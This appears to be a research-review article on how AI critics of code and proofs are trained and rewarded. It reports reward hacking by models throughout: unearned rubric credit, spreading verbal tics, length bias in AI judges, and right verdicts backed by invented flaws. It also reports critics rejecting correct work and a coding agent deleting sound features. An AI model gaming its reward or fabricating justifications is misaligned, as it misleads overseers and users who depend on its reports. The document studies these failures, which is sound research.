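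People sometimes rate critiques lower for being harsh. Goldberg and colleagues found that NeurIPS authors scored reviews recommending the rejection of their own paper 1.4 points lower on a 7-point scale than reviews recommending acceptance, after accounting for differences in the reviews' length and quality. Authors have a stake in the verdict, whereas CriticGPT's contractors had no reason to want the code to be sound. For most of the data, they had just inserted the bugs themselves, so they probably didn't favor lenient critiques for the same reason.

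Raters may also reward confidence, since a critique that states a doubtful claim flatly may seem more expert than one that admits doubt. None of the experiments above varied how confident a critique sounded, and CriticGPT's form had no question about it. The closest finding is that padded reviews seemed better supported to readers. This shows that readers can mistake presentation for evidence, but it concerns only length.

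### AI raters of critiques

In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model rates critiques. They had a range of models criticize answers to questions that combine text and images, and GPT-4.1 scored the critiques from 0 to 10. To make its scores more consistent, they also showed GPT-4.1 a reference critique with a set score of 8, which GPT-4o had written with access to the correct answer.

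Longer critiques got higher scores, and no model whose critiques averaged under 1,000 in length scored above 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, averaged 8.2, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 6.9. The larger version was no worse at telling whether an answer was right (83.4% against 82.9%). Zeng and colleagues attribute the smaller version's lead to its longer critiques.

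This is a correlation between models, and the longer critiques may have been better. Zeng and colleagues point out that they often contained more complete, step-by-step reasoning. But GPT-4.1 had a reference critique to compare against, and the correlation with length was still there. The researchers argue from case studies that the reference makes the scores more reliable, but it may do so without removing a bias toward length. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge barely changed the ranking of five models. That rules out a bias specific to GPT models, but both judges could still be biased toward length.

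*ScholarPeer* (2026) offers evidence in the other direction. It presents a system that writes peer reviews, and its developers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare the system's reviews with those of rival systems. The judge consistently preferred ScholarPeer's reviews, which averaged 597 words, to those of the strongest rival trained for the task, which averaged 2,156. The developers, who were testing their own system, conclude that a bias towards long text is not a concern here. That conclusion is too strong, because a judge that favours length will still choose a shorter review if it is enough better. The result does show that any preference for length isn't large enough to decide every comparison.

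Settling the question would require running the NeurIPS design with AI judges, showing them the same critique with and without padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did something close to this for ordinary answers. It included 50 pairs in which one answer was the other plus filler that added no facts. Judging on quality alone would produce a tie or a slight preference for the shorter version. Three judge models favoured the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The same models nearly always chose a complete answer over a cut-off one, so they favoured filler even though they could recognise missing content.

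Judges also mistake informative answers for correct ones. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was usually the right choice, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. On data rebalanced so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. If the same holds for critiques, a judge could do well on a test set in which long critiques are good, then fail once a critic has learned to write long, bad ones.

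### How training magnifies a small preference

Goldberg and colleagues cite several papers from 2022 to 2024 which found that language models strongly favour longer responses when evaluating them, and that training on these evaluations can lead models to write longer responses.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one model to reply to patients as a counsellor and another to write stories, each against a reward model built from people's preferences. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and training made those with above-average scores more likely. A habit therefore spreads if it raises a response's score even slightly above the group's average.

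In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" by the end, whatever the prompt. The reward models' scores kept rising, but scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the habits the researchers had discovered did not prevent the problem.

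Baldo and colleagues note that a reply starting with "Okay" is harmless, but that it becomes a problem when most replies start that way. Similarly, a nitpick about missing error handling may be reasonable in one critique and useless when the critic attaches it to every program. CriticGPT's three published samples may show such a habit. All of them, including the one with the nitpick about non-string messages, end with a sentence saying that the reader must fix the issues. Three samples are too few to tell whether the reward model gave this ending higher scores or the critic picked it up elsewhere.

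Another approach replaces the general preference with a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria for each question. A language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models this way on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the graders' decisions.

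Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions, so by the end the model was mostly learning to get credit it hadn't earned. With the strong grader, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer didn't state, or accepted a point that was on the same topic but didn't meet the criterion.

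Better grading didn't solve everything. On medical questions, even after training with the strong grader, frontier judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, while judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the answers from before training on 78%. On a 7-point scale, the trained answers gained about 1 point for completeness but lost almost 3 for conciseness and nearly 1 for factual correctness. They were longer and made more factual claims, and more of those claims were wrong. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between this imbalance and the results a correlation, because they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the effect disappeared. They also trained each setup only once.

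None of this involved critiques, but it extends easily to critics. Suppose a rubric gives credit for noticing that a loop skips the last element of a list. A critique that says the code "may not handle boundary conditions correctly" is on the same topic, and a weak grader may accept it. The critic can say the same about almost any program with a loop. CriticGPT's form was better balanced than these rubrics because two of its six questions were about bad claims, though the reward model used only the overall score. Adding a criterion such as "contains no false claims" to a rubric is easy, but the grader would have to check every claim in the critique to apply it. To apply the criterion about the loop, the grader only has to find one sentence.

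## Does training on human preferences make critics report more flaws?

In the best-documented test, CriticGPT made fewer claims after preference training, and fewer bad ones, than ChatGPT did when OpenAI prompted it to do the same job. Raters who like long critiques and rarely punish false claims ought to have the opposite effect, producing a critic that reports more and more flaws. The comparison has weaknesses, though, and the result probably depended on how OpenAI collected its ratings.

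### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Contractors planted the bugs in code ChatGPT had written, a step McAleese and colleagues call tampering, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The bugs had to get past a critic model, which OpenAI changed twice. As a result, many bugs were hard for ChatGPT to find, and many others were hard for an early version of CriticGPT.

Planted bugs teach a critic to find bugs only if the critic can't recognize the edits some other way. If contractors tended to name new variables in a certain way, for example, the critic could learn to spot the edit without understanding the bug. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size, which suggests the edits had no easy giveaway.

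After the contractors ranked critiques of the altered programs, OpenAI trained the reward model on their overall scores and on as many comparisons of ordinary ChatGPT answers as its computing resources allowed. It then trained the critic to score highly on the reward model, using proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. It used only critique prompts in this stage.

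McAleese and colleagues planted bugs for two other reasons. Contractors with no known bug to look for might not notice when every critique missed something important. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe flaw, so comparing critiques of them does little to show which critic is better at finding one.

### What changed after training

McAleese and colleagues report that the trained critic was more conservative than prompted ChatGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, with much higher precision but lower recall. Both models received the same prompt, so different instructions can't explain the gap.

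CriticGPT also wrote fewer comments than ChatGPT. OpenAI built a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one by its reward-model score plus an adjustable bonus for each comment. At each of four matching settings, CriticGPT's critiques averaged two fewer comments than ChatGPT's (2, 3, 4 and 5, compared with 4, 5, 6 and 7).

Some of the gain in precision may come from brevity, since contractors rated whole critiques and a shorter one has fewer chances to contain a bad claim. But training the critic itself seems to have mattered too, because using the critics' reward model to choose among ChatGPT's critiques did not produce high precision, even at the setting that averaged four comments.

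Although its critiques were shorter, CriticGPT missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did at every model size OpenAI tried. By a rough extrapolation, a ChatGPT-style model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training, before any preference training, to catch as many. When contractors compared the two models' critiques of bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time, even though CriticGPT's were usually shorter.

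CriticGPT's critiques still contained bad claims much more often than critiques written by humans, partly because contractors working alone made fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate of bad claims "still quite high".

### A fairer baseline changes the result

The ChatGPT model in these comparisons had already gone through preference training on ratings of ordinary answers. The comparisons therefore show what happened when OpenAI trained a model on ratings of critiques instead. They can't establish whether preference training makes critics report more flaws, because they don't show how the same model would have criticized code before any such training.

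The production version of ChatGPT had also received much more training data and computing power than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues thought this might partly explain CriticGPT's lower recall, so they trained a second ChatGPT on a subset of the data for a similar length of time. To make the comparison fair, they kept the version from that run that caught the most planted bugs.

| CriticGPT without search, compared with | Planted bugs | Bugs that ChatGPT made by itself |
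|---|---|---|
| Production ChatGPT | Catches more | Higher precision, lower recall |
| ChatGPT with a similar amount of training | Catches more | Higher precision, higher recall |

Compared with the second baseline, CriticGPT gained precision without losing recall. Training on critiques seems to have made it better at the task, and the lower recall in the first comparison may partly reflect a smaller training budget. McAleese and colleagues did not report how many comments the second baseline wrote, so it's unclear whether CriticGPT also made fewer claims than a model with equal training.

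### What critics learn from planted bugs

When developers train a critic on bugs they planted, it also learns which types of bug they tend to plant. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found this when they compared its results on planted bugs with its results on ChatGPT's own mistakes, where it had a smaller advantage over production ChatGPT.

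The reward probably encouraged this. Raters who have a description of the planted bug will look for it first, and they will credit a claim about something else only if they check it and find it important. The critic is therefore rarely rewarded for mentioning kinds of mistakes that contractors rarely plant. Some of CriticGPT's apparent caution may be specialization, which would make it report too few unfamiliar bugs without making it more careful about familiar ones. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert bugs that look more like a language model's own mistakes, but had not tried it.

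The researchers trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, without planted bugs. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own bugs. The researchers suspect that raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model less reliable.

This evidence is weaker than the main results. GPT-4 scored the critics using the questions contractors normally answered, and the researchers presented no human ratings for these critics. They also note that the result holds for the amount of computing power they had. They only suspect that rater disagreement is the cause. Another possible cause is that more of the unmodified code is sound, which gives a critic less practice at finding serious bugs. The scores also weren't broken down by type of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether critics trained without planted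 bugs invented more problems, missed more real ones or both.

### Answers that contractors had called flawless

When McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers rated "flawless", its critiques led contractors to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% without a critique. They ran it without the search procedure, and it had little relevant training because most of the answers weren't about code.

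So CriticGPT's reports were informative, but three out of four led to no substantial change. Some of those will have described small but real flaws, and others nitpicks or invented problems. McAleese and colleagues did not report what share of the "flawless" answers CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged 5%, it would be a useful filter, but if it flagged 80%, contractors would have to review most of the answers again.

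They tried narrowing the list by looking first at the answers whose critiques got a high score from the reward model. Those critiques found a real problem more often and invented problems less often. This is a good sign for the training signal, since it suggests the reward model had not mostly learned to favor critiques that looked thorough.

Critics were less useful on hard programming problems. McAleese and colleagues paired ChatGPT solutions to competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code, and seeing a critique of each solution did not help them significantly. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each correct solution, but the critic got only one attempt at finding the bug, which the researchers suspect was too few. The critic also had to comment on the correct solution, which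 had no serious bug to find. They ran this test on an early critic, and longer searches or newer models might do better.

### What the request to find faults does on its own

A critic may report too many flaws because it was told to look for them, regardless of how it was trained. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested this with over 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. They asked five models whether each program met its description. Under one prompt, the models only had to answer yes or no. Under another, they also had to explain their answer. Under the most demanding prompt, they had to explain any "no" and then fix the code.

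On HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs (26%) when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 120 (73%) when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0, so with the longer request it caught four more bugs but raised 77 more false alarms.

The prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o had not yet written an explanation or a fix when it answered. The instruction to explain and repair any bad program was apparently enough to make it reject more good ones.

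Other models changed less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from rejecting 26% of the correct programs to 36%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 26% to 34%. Mistral's open model became slightly more lenient when it only had to explain its verdict, rejecting 31% of correct programs instead of 36% and accepting 15% of buggy ones instead of 7%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. In 48% of them, the model claimed that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without giving an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% invented a requirement, 13% claimed an error at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to") and 12% misread the description. Few complained about speed, style or rounding. This suggests that asking a model to find faults produces more invented problems than nitpicks, but the format may exaggerate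 the difference, because a model that has just answered "no" has to justify rejecting the program and a remark about style wouldn't be enough.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they differ between experiments that nominally used the same model and tasks. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o rejected 48% of HumanEval's correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 89% when also asked to explain and fix. These figures are 16 to 21 points higher than those in the later paper. The increase from the simple prompt to the demanding one was similar in both papers.

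The earlier experiment also included a prompt that asked the model to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does and compare the two point by point, with no request for a fix. Without any additional training, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct programs under this prompt, up from 11% under the explain-and-fix prompt. However, the experiment used only correct programs, so a prompt that made the model accept every program would have scored best. The new prompt also lowered Gemini's score on one of the three sets of tasks.

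Developers can also push a critic to report more or fewer flaws. The prompts for code-review systems in *CR-Bench* (2026) include an instruction to report only issues that the model is confident are real bugs, which raises the reporting threshold. Another instruction lowers it by saying that it is better to report a potential bug than to miss a real one.

### Do newer models still find faults in sound work?

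The models in these experiments are now old, but much newer ones still tend to find something to change. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents (models that read and edit files by themselves) five proposed code changes with no planted defect. Wynter told them to review each change against the project's conventions and fix any problems it introduced. Three Claude models each tried every change five times, for 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5, the smallest, edited the code in 16 runs. Sonnet 5.5 edited it in all 25. Fable 5.1, the largest, edited it in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other 5.

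When the agents were told to fix the findings on an external checker's list, they made no edits to the sound changes, because the list was empty. Wynter owns the company that sells the checker, and points out that the two groups of agents had different instructions, so it's unclear how much of the result came from the empty list and how much from no longer asking the agents to look for problems. In another test, Haiku and Sonnet received comments from GitHub's Copilot reviewer on the same sound changes, and each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs.

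Five code changes are a small sample, and editing a change isn't quite the same as claiming that it is broken. "Sound" also means only that Wynter planted no defect. Four of the changes with planted defects did not compile for unrelated reasons, so some of the edits to the supposedly sound ones may have been justified. This problem is common when measuring false alarms. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), a few of the "correct" functions that models had rejected were wrong in ways the tests had missed.

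Models show the same habit when they judge mathematical proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a model that rejected a valid proof because it built the Borel sets, a standard collection of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals when the model expected open ones. Both constructions give the same collection. Other proofs were rejected for omitting a routine step that mathematicians normally skip.

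A critic can raise many false alarms without being strict. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three checking systems flagged valid research proofs over notation or nonexistent gaps, and also approved proofs with real errors. Raising the reporting threshold would not help such a critic, because it is no more confident about real flaws than about invented ones.

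Models that judge whether an answer is correct often make the opposite mistake, and *Checking the Checkers* concludes that they lean towards accepting answers. In one of its examples, a language model judging answers to 500 mathematics problems accepted 34% of the wrong answers and rejected 16% of the right ones. There are exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM, a model for scoring mathematics answers, which accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Whether a model accepts too much or too little therefore depends on the model and the task as well as on the request.

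None of this completely separates the effect of prompting from that of preference training. The models that Jin and Chen and Wynter tested were finished assistants, which developers usually train on people's preferences. That training may have taught them to accept what a request implies, including that there is something to fix. Testing this would require giving the same prompts to a model before and after its preference training.

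### The same critics before and after training on AI preferences

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, provide a more direct before-and-after comparison, although the raters were AI. They had five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters each write several critiques of the same answers, which contained no planted bugs. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, picked the better critique in each pair. They then trained the critics with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred critique in each pair more likely without a separate reward model. These critics served as a baseline for their own method, which rewards critiques according to the revisions they lead to.

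For one of the five, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, people compared critiques of 200 answers. They preferred the critiques from its preference-trained version to those from the original and from a much larger Llama model. However, answers revised with the preferred critiques were no better than those revised with either of the other models' critiques. When Yu and colleagues looked at why, they found that the preference-trained critic's analysis was often richer and more thorough, but its suggestions were vaguer. It also sometimes made incorrect claims or criticized the wrong part of the answer.

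That is close to what the simple story predicts. But the researchers did not count the claims in each critique, so a "richer" critique could contain more claims or longer explanations of the same ones. They also did not report whether the original critic made incorrect claims less often.

When GPT-4 compared revised answers with the originals across all tasks, the revisions did better after preference training for three of the five critics, the same for one and worse for another. On mathematics, they did worse for four of the five. Mathematics is also where raters can most easily miss errors in an impressive critique, which may explain the drop.

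### When flagging rises, falls or stays the same

Preference training changes how sure a critic has to be before it reports a flaw, so the effect depends on where the critic starts. A model that already rejects most correct programs can move further toward caution than toward harshness. ChatGPT, which made four to seven comments per program, was also reporting more than OpenAI's contractors wanted. The contractors had a known bug to check against, a short description of it to compare with the models' critiques, and instructions to prefer accurate, concise critiques. Flagging fell under these conditions.

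The number of claims would probably rise in a critic that starts out too lenient, such as the model that accepted a third of the wrong mathematics answers. If raters reward it for catching mistakes it used to let through, it should learn to report more of them, and many of the new reports would be correct. A rise in claims is therefore not a sign of bad training by itself, but it is one when raters can't tell real flaws from invented ones and choose the critique that looks more thorough. The results from Yu and colleagues suggest this happens, but they don't establish it without a count of claims.

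The number of flaws critics report could also stay about the same if raters often disagree, because the reward model would then learn little preference for longer or shorter lists. A consistent preference for length among raters could still increase the number, because random disagreement averages out over thousands of comparisons while a shared bias remains.

Training can make the same critic report more flaws of one kind and fewer of another. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs that contractors liked to plant and reported fewer of the kinds they seldom planted, so its total number of comments doesn't show either change. The prompt can also change what a critic reports after training. OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT on requests for critiques, with one prompt for all models. If a developer later tells such a critic to be thorough, or to suggest a fix for everything it finds, the critic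 may lose some of the caution it learned.

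## Why can a critic earn full reward for a right verdict with a made-up reason?

Preference training needs raters who read the critique. For mathematics and code, developers often reward only the critic's verdict, because they can check it against an answer key, a set of tests or an expert's mark. This avoids the raters' bias towards long critiques, but the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. A critic that rejects a flawed proof by citing an invented flaw gets the same reward as one that finds the real flaw.

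Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* while training a critic of mathematical proofs for DeepSeek. Their remedy, meta-verification, uses a second model to check the critic's reasons.

### How the reward works

DeepSeek's critic reads a problem and a proof written in ordinary language, summarizes any flaws and scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof whose logic is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. To get correct scores for training, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from a contest-mathematics website, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of the proofs.

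If the expert's score is s and the critic's is s′, the reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

The critic gets nothing if its response is in the wrong format, but the format check only looks for set phrases and a score.

Suppose step 3 of a proof divides by a quantity that can be zero, and the expert scored the proof 0. One critique points out the division and gives a 0, so it earns a reward of 1. Another misses the division, wrongly claims that step 5 misuses a theorem, and gives a 0, so it also earns 1. A third finds the division but treats it as a minor slip and gives a 0.5, so it earns 0.5, half as much as the critique that made up a flaw.

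When the expert gives a sound proof a 1, a critic that invents a fatal error and gives it a 0 earns no reward, and one that invents a minor error and gives it a 0.5 earns half. The critic therefore has a reason not to mark down proofs it can recognize as sound. But it loses nothing if it invents a quibble and still gives the proof a 1.

### Getting the verdict right without finding the flaw

A critic is most likely to reach the right verdict by finding the flaw, but it can also guess from the difficulty of the problem, the style of the proof or the fact that most proofs in its training data fail. Suppose 60% of the training proofs deserve a 0, 20% a 0.5 and 20% a 1. A critic that gives every proof a 0 without reading it earns 0.7 on average (0.6 from the first group and 0.1 from the second). Saying that it only suspects a flaw would earn it no more than inventing an explanation.

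In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on about 20,000 proofs with a simpler reward that depended only on whether the critic correctly judged the proof right or wrong. They point out that random guessing earns this reward half the time, so training can reinforce whatever the critic wrote before its verdict. Some of their critics began to repeat phrases, interrupt themselves or give a verdict with almost no justification. When such a response ended in the right verdict, training made the habit more common, and the critic's output often deteriorated badly within 5 to 10 training steps.

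They fixed this with a second language model that cancels the reward when it finds such oddities. That model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent explanation of an invented flaw would still earn the full reward.

### How often the reasons are wrong

The benchmark *AdvancedMathBench* includes 888 model-written proofs in which experts marked every error and separated fatal errors from easily repaired ones. The eleven models tested rejected an average of 57% of the invalid proofs. The average fell to 45% when a rejection counted only if another model, using the experts' notes, also found its reasons adequate. About a fifth of the correct rejections therefore lacked an adequate reason. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the figure fell from 73% to 55%.

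The model that compared the reasons agreed with human experts 97% of the time, so the gap is probably real. But the gap includes incomplete explanations as well as invented flaws, and the benchmark tested finished models regardless of how they were trained. The results show that right verdicts with bad reasons are common enough for a verdict-only reward to reinforce them.

Filtering critiques by verdict leaves the same kind of error behind. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirror-Critique, a method for training critics of mathematics answers. A small language model saw the correct solution and wrote critiques of other solutions, and the researchers kept only the critiques with the right verdict. People checked 30 critiques from each of two datasets and found the content sound in 80% of one sample and 77% of the other.

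Even the example they chose to publish contains an error. The question asks for the fewest games that 16 teams must play so that, among any three teams, at least two have met. The critique rightly rejects the answer 65 and gives the correct one, 56. But its first step states the wrong condition, which would rule out any three teams having all played each other. The error didn't affect the verdict, so the critique passed the filter.

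### How meta-verification works

Shao and colleagues first trained a critic with the verdict-only reward. Mathematicians then graded its critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades from the problem, the proof and the critique. They continued training the critic with a new reward, the product of the format check, the score reward and the meta-verifier's grade.

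Under the grading rules, the grader mainly checks whether each flaw that a critique reports exists and whether the critique analyses it correctly. A critique gets 0 if all of its claims are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if every claim is well founded but it misdescribes something or gives the proof a score that doesn't fit the flaws it found. Otherwise it gets 1. A critique that reports no flaws and calls the proof correct gets 1 even if the proof has obvious errors, because the score reward already penalizes missed errors.

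The table applies these rules to the proof with the division by zero, which the expert scored 0.

| Critique | Critic's score | Verdict-only reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the division by zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports it and adds an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reports only an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the division but calls it minor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
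| Finds nothing wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The new reward also gives nothing to a critic that invents a minor error in a sound proof and scores the proof 0.5. Such a critic used to earn half of the reward.

The rules don't settle what counts as a flaw. Shao and colleagues told the critic that a proof may cite a result from a paper only if it also proves that result. Many mathematicians would call it a nitpick to object that a cited result wasn't proved, but a meta-verifier that follows the same rules should accept the objection.

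### When guessing still pays

Suppose a proof has a minor error, so the expert's score is 0.5, and the critic has only one doubtful claim, which is true with probability p. If the critic makes the claim and scores the proof 0.5, it earns 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, or p on average. If it reports no flaws and scores the proof 1, it earns 0.5, because its score is off by 0.5 and the meta-verifier gives full marks to an empty list of flaws. So guessing earns more on average only if p is above 50%. Under the verdict-only reward, the guess would have earned 1 whether or not the claim was true.

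The threshold is the same for a fatal error. If the critic is sure that a proof is broken but can't find the error, it can give the proof a 0 without naming a flaw. That score doesn't fit an empty list of flaws, so the meta-verifier gives the critique a 0.5, and the critic earns 0.5 in total. A guess earns p on average, so it is worth making only if p is above 50%.

The middle grade also affects how many claims the critic should make. A critique with one true claim and nine invented ones gets 0.5, the same as a critique with one of each. If a critic makes n independent claims, each true with probability p, and its score for the proof is right, the average grade is

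pⁿ + ½(1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ)

The first term covers critiques in which every claim is true, and the second covers those that mix true and false claims. If each claim has a 20% chance of being true, a single claim earns 0.2 on average and a list of ten earns 0.45. If each has an 80% chance, a single claim earns 0.8 and a list of ten earns only 0.55. A critic that knows what is wrong should make only one claim. If a critic's claims are probably false, a long list earns more than a single claim but less than the 0.5 it would get for giving the right score with no claims. The critic also has no reason to look for a second real flaw, because the first already earns the full grade.

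This calculation follows from the published rules and assumes the meta-verifier makes no mistakes. Shao and colleagues don't report whether their critiques became longer or shorter.

### What changed after retraining

On proofs held out from training, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

The meta-verifier did the grading, which weakens this result. The critic had just been rewarded in training for analyses that this same model accepted, so its grades would rise whether it learned to report real flaws or learned which invented ones the meta-verifier accepts. The paper gives no expert grades for the retrained critic's analyses.

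The average also hides the error rate among critiques that report flaws, because a critique that finds no flaws and calls the proof correct scores 1. If half of the critiques did this, for example, an average of 0.85 would mean the rest averaged only 0.70.

*AdvancedMathBench* trained the same 35-billion-parameter model once with a verdict-only reward and once with a reward that also graded its reasons. On 94 held-out proofs, the verdict-only critic rejected 67% of the invalid ones and the other critic rejected 72%. Both accepted about 66% of the valid ones. The difference is fewer than five proofs, so it is weak evidence that checking reasons also improves verdicts. The paper's meta-verifier could also compare each critique with an expert's notes on the same proof, so its task was easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

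Multiplying the rewards may limit what the critic learns. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied critics that judge whether an image matches a description. They show that with multiplied rewards, the critic learns about its reasons only from responses in which its verdict was right. It gets no credit for finding the real fault if its verdict is wrong, and a weak critic gets many verdicts wrong early in training. Adding the check on reasons this way barely improved verdict accuracy, which fits DeepSeek's unchanged accuracy. Training verdicts and reasons as separate tasks worked much better.

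### Using meta-verification to label new proofs

As DeepSeek's proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts needed more time to score its proofs. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring. The critic writes n separate critiques of each new proof. The meta-verification step runs m checks on each critique that reports a flaw, and the critique counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.

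The researchers then look at the critiques with the lowest score. If at least k of them are valid, that score becomes the proof's label. If no critique reports a legitimate flaw, the label is 1. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they give no figures for the agreement and don't report the values of n, m and k they used.

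Majority voting works well if the checks make unrelated mistakes. If each check has a 20% chance of accepting an invented flaw, independently of the others, a majority of five accepts it only 6% of the time. But some invented flaws are more convincing than others. If one fools each check 60% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 68% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely.

Shao and colleagues note that writing more critiques raises the chance of catching a real flaw but also gives the critic more chances to invent one. Suppose each critique of a sound proof has a 5% chance of containing an invented fatal flaw that survives the vote, and two such critiques are enough to label the proof 0. The proof then gets the wrong label 6% of the time with 8 critiques and 84% of the time with 64. The number of critiques judged valid that is required to label a proof 0 therefore has to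 rise with the number written.

### Errors in the meta-verifier

The experts' grades are the main protection against a bad meta-verifier. Shao and colleagues also rely on flaws being easier to check than to find, and say that language models need fewer examples to learn to check flaws than to learn to find them. As with human readers, checking has a smaller advantage when the flaw is invented.

The meta-verifier learned from a reward for matching the experts' grades, with no check on its reasons. Like the first critic, it can earn full reward for the right grade with a made-up explanation. This does less harm, because only its grade affects the critic's training. But the meta-verifier may have learned to grade by superficial signs that a critic can learn to imitate, such as how precisely a critique cites a step. Zhang and colleagues warn that critics can exploit language models in this role.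 They avoid the problem by having the critic draw a box around the fault in the image, because a formula can check the box.

In DeepSeek's design, the meta-checks are especially likely to share the critic's blind spots, because the researchers trained one model to do both tasks.

If every critique misses a flaw in a proof, the automated procedure gives the proof a 1, and a later critic that finds the flaw would lose reward for reporting it.

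Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a case in which different model judges made the same mistake. Their NVIDIA system, which borrows heavily from DeepSeek's, scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its own judges had estimated about 32, and so did a separate jury of models afterwards. The difference came from two proofs that the official graders gave one point each, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a shared blind spot. The error is small, and the judges were too generous, so the case is evidence about missed flaws rather than invented ones.

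### Training data with too many wrong answers

Yang and colleagues trained the Mirror-Critique critic to end each critique with "True" or "False", and rewarded it only for getting that word right. In one experiment, about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the critic quickly moved towards calling everything false. Calling every solution false earns the reward about 75% of the time, but it also requires the critic to explain a nonexistent mistake in every correct solution.

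When the researchers sampled correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, the critic stopped defaulting to "False". Always answering "False" then earns the reward only half the time, so checking the solution can earn more. But balanced data doesn't make the critic's reasons more accurate, because the reward still depends only on the verdict at the end.

*AdvancedMathBench* reports the same imbalance even though its reward did check reasons. Experts annotated the most difficult and error-prone proofs, most of which turned out to be invalid. After this data was added, the critic rejected 80% of invalid proofs, up from 72%, but accepted 57% of valid ones, down from 66%.

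They corrected this by adding about 1,200 valid proofs. Models made these by repairing the flawed proofs as the experts had suggested, and strong models checked the results. The critic then accepted 81% of valid proofs and still rejected 77% of invalid ones. The repaired proofs may have helped partly by showing the critic what a proof can leave out. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs 95 times, and in 94 of those cases it had been too strict.

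### When the critic reports too little

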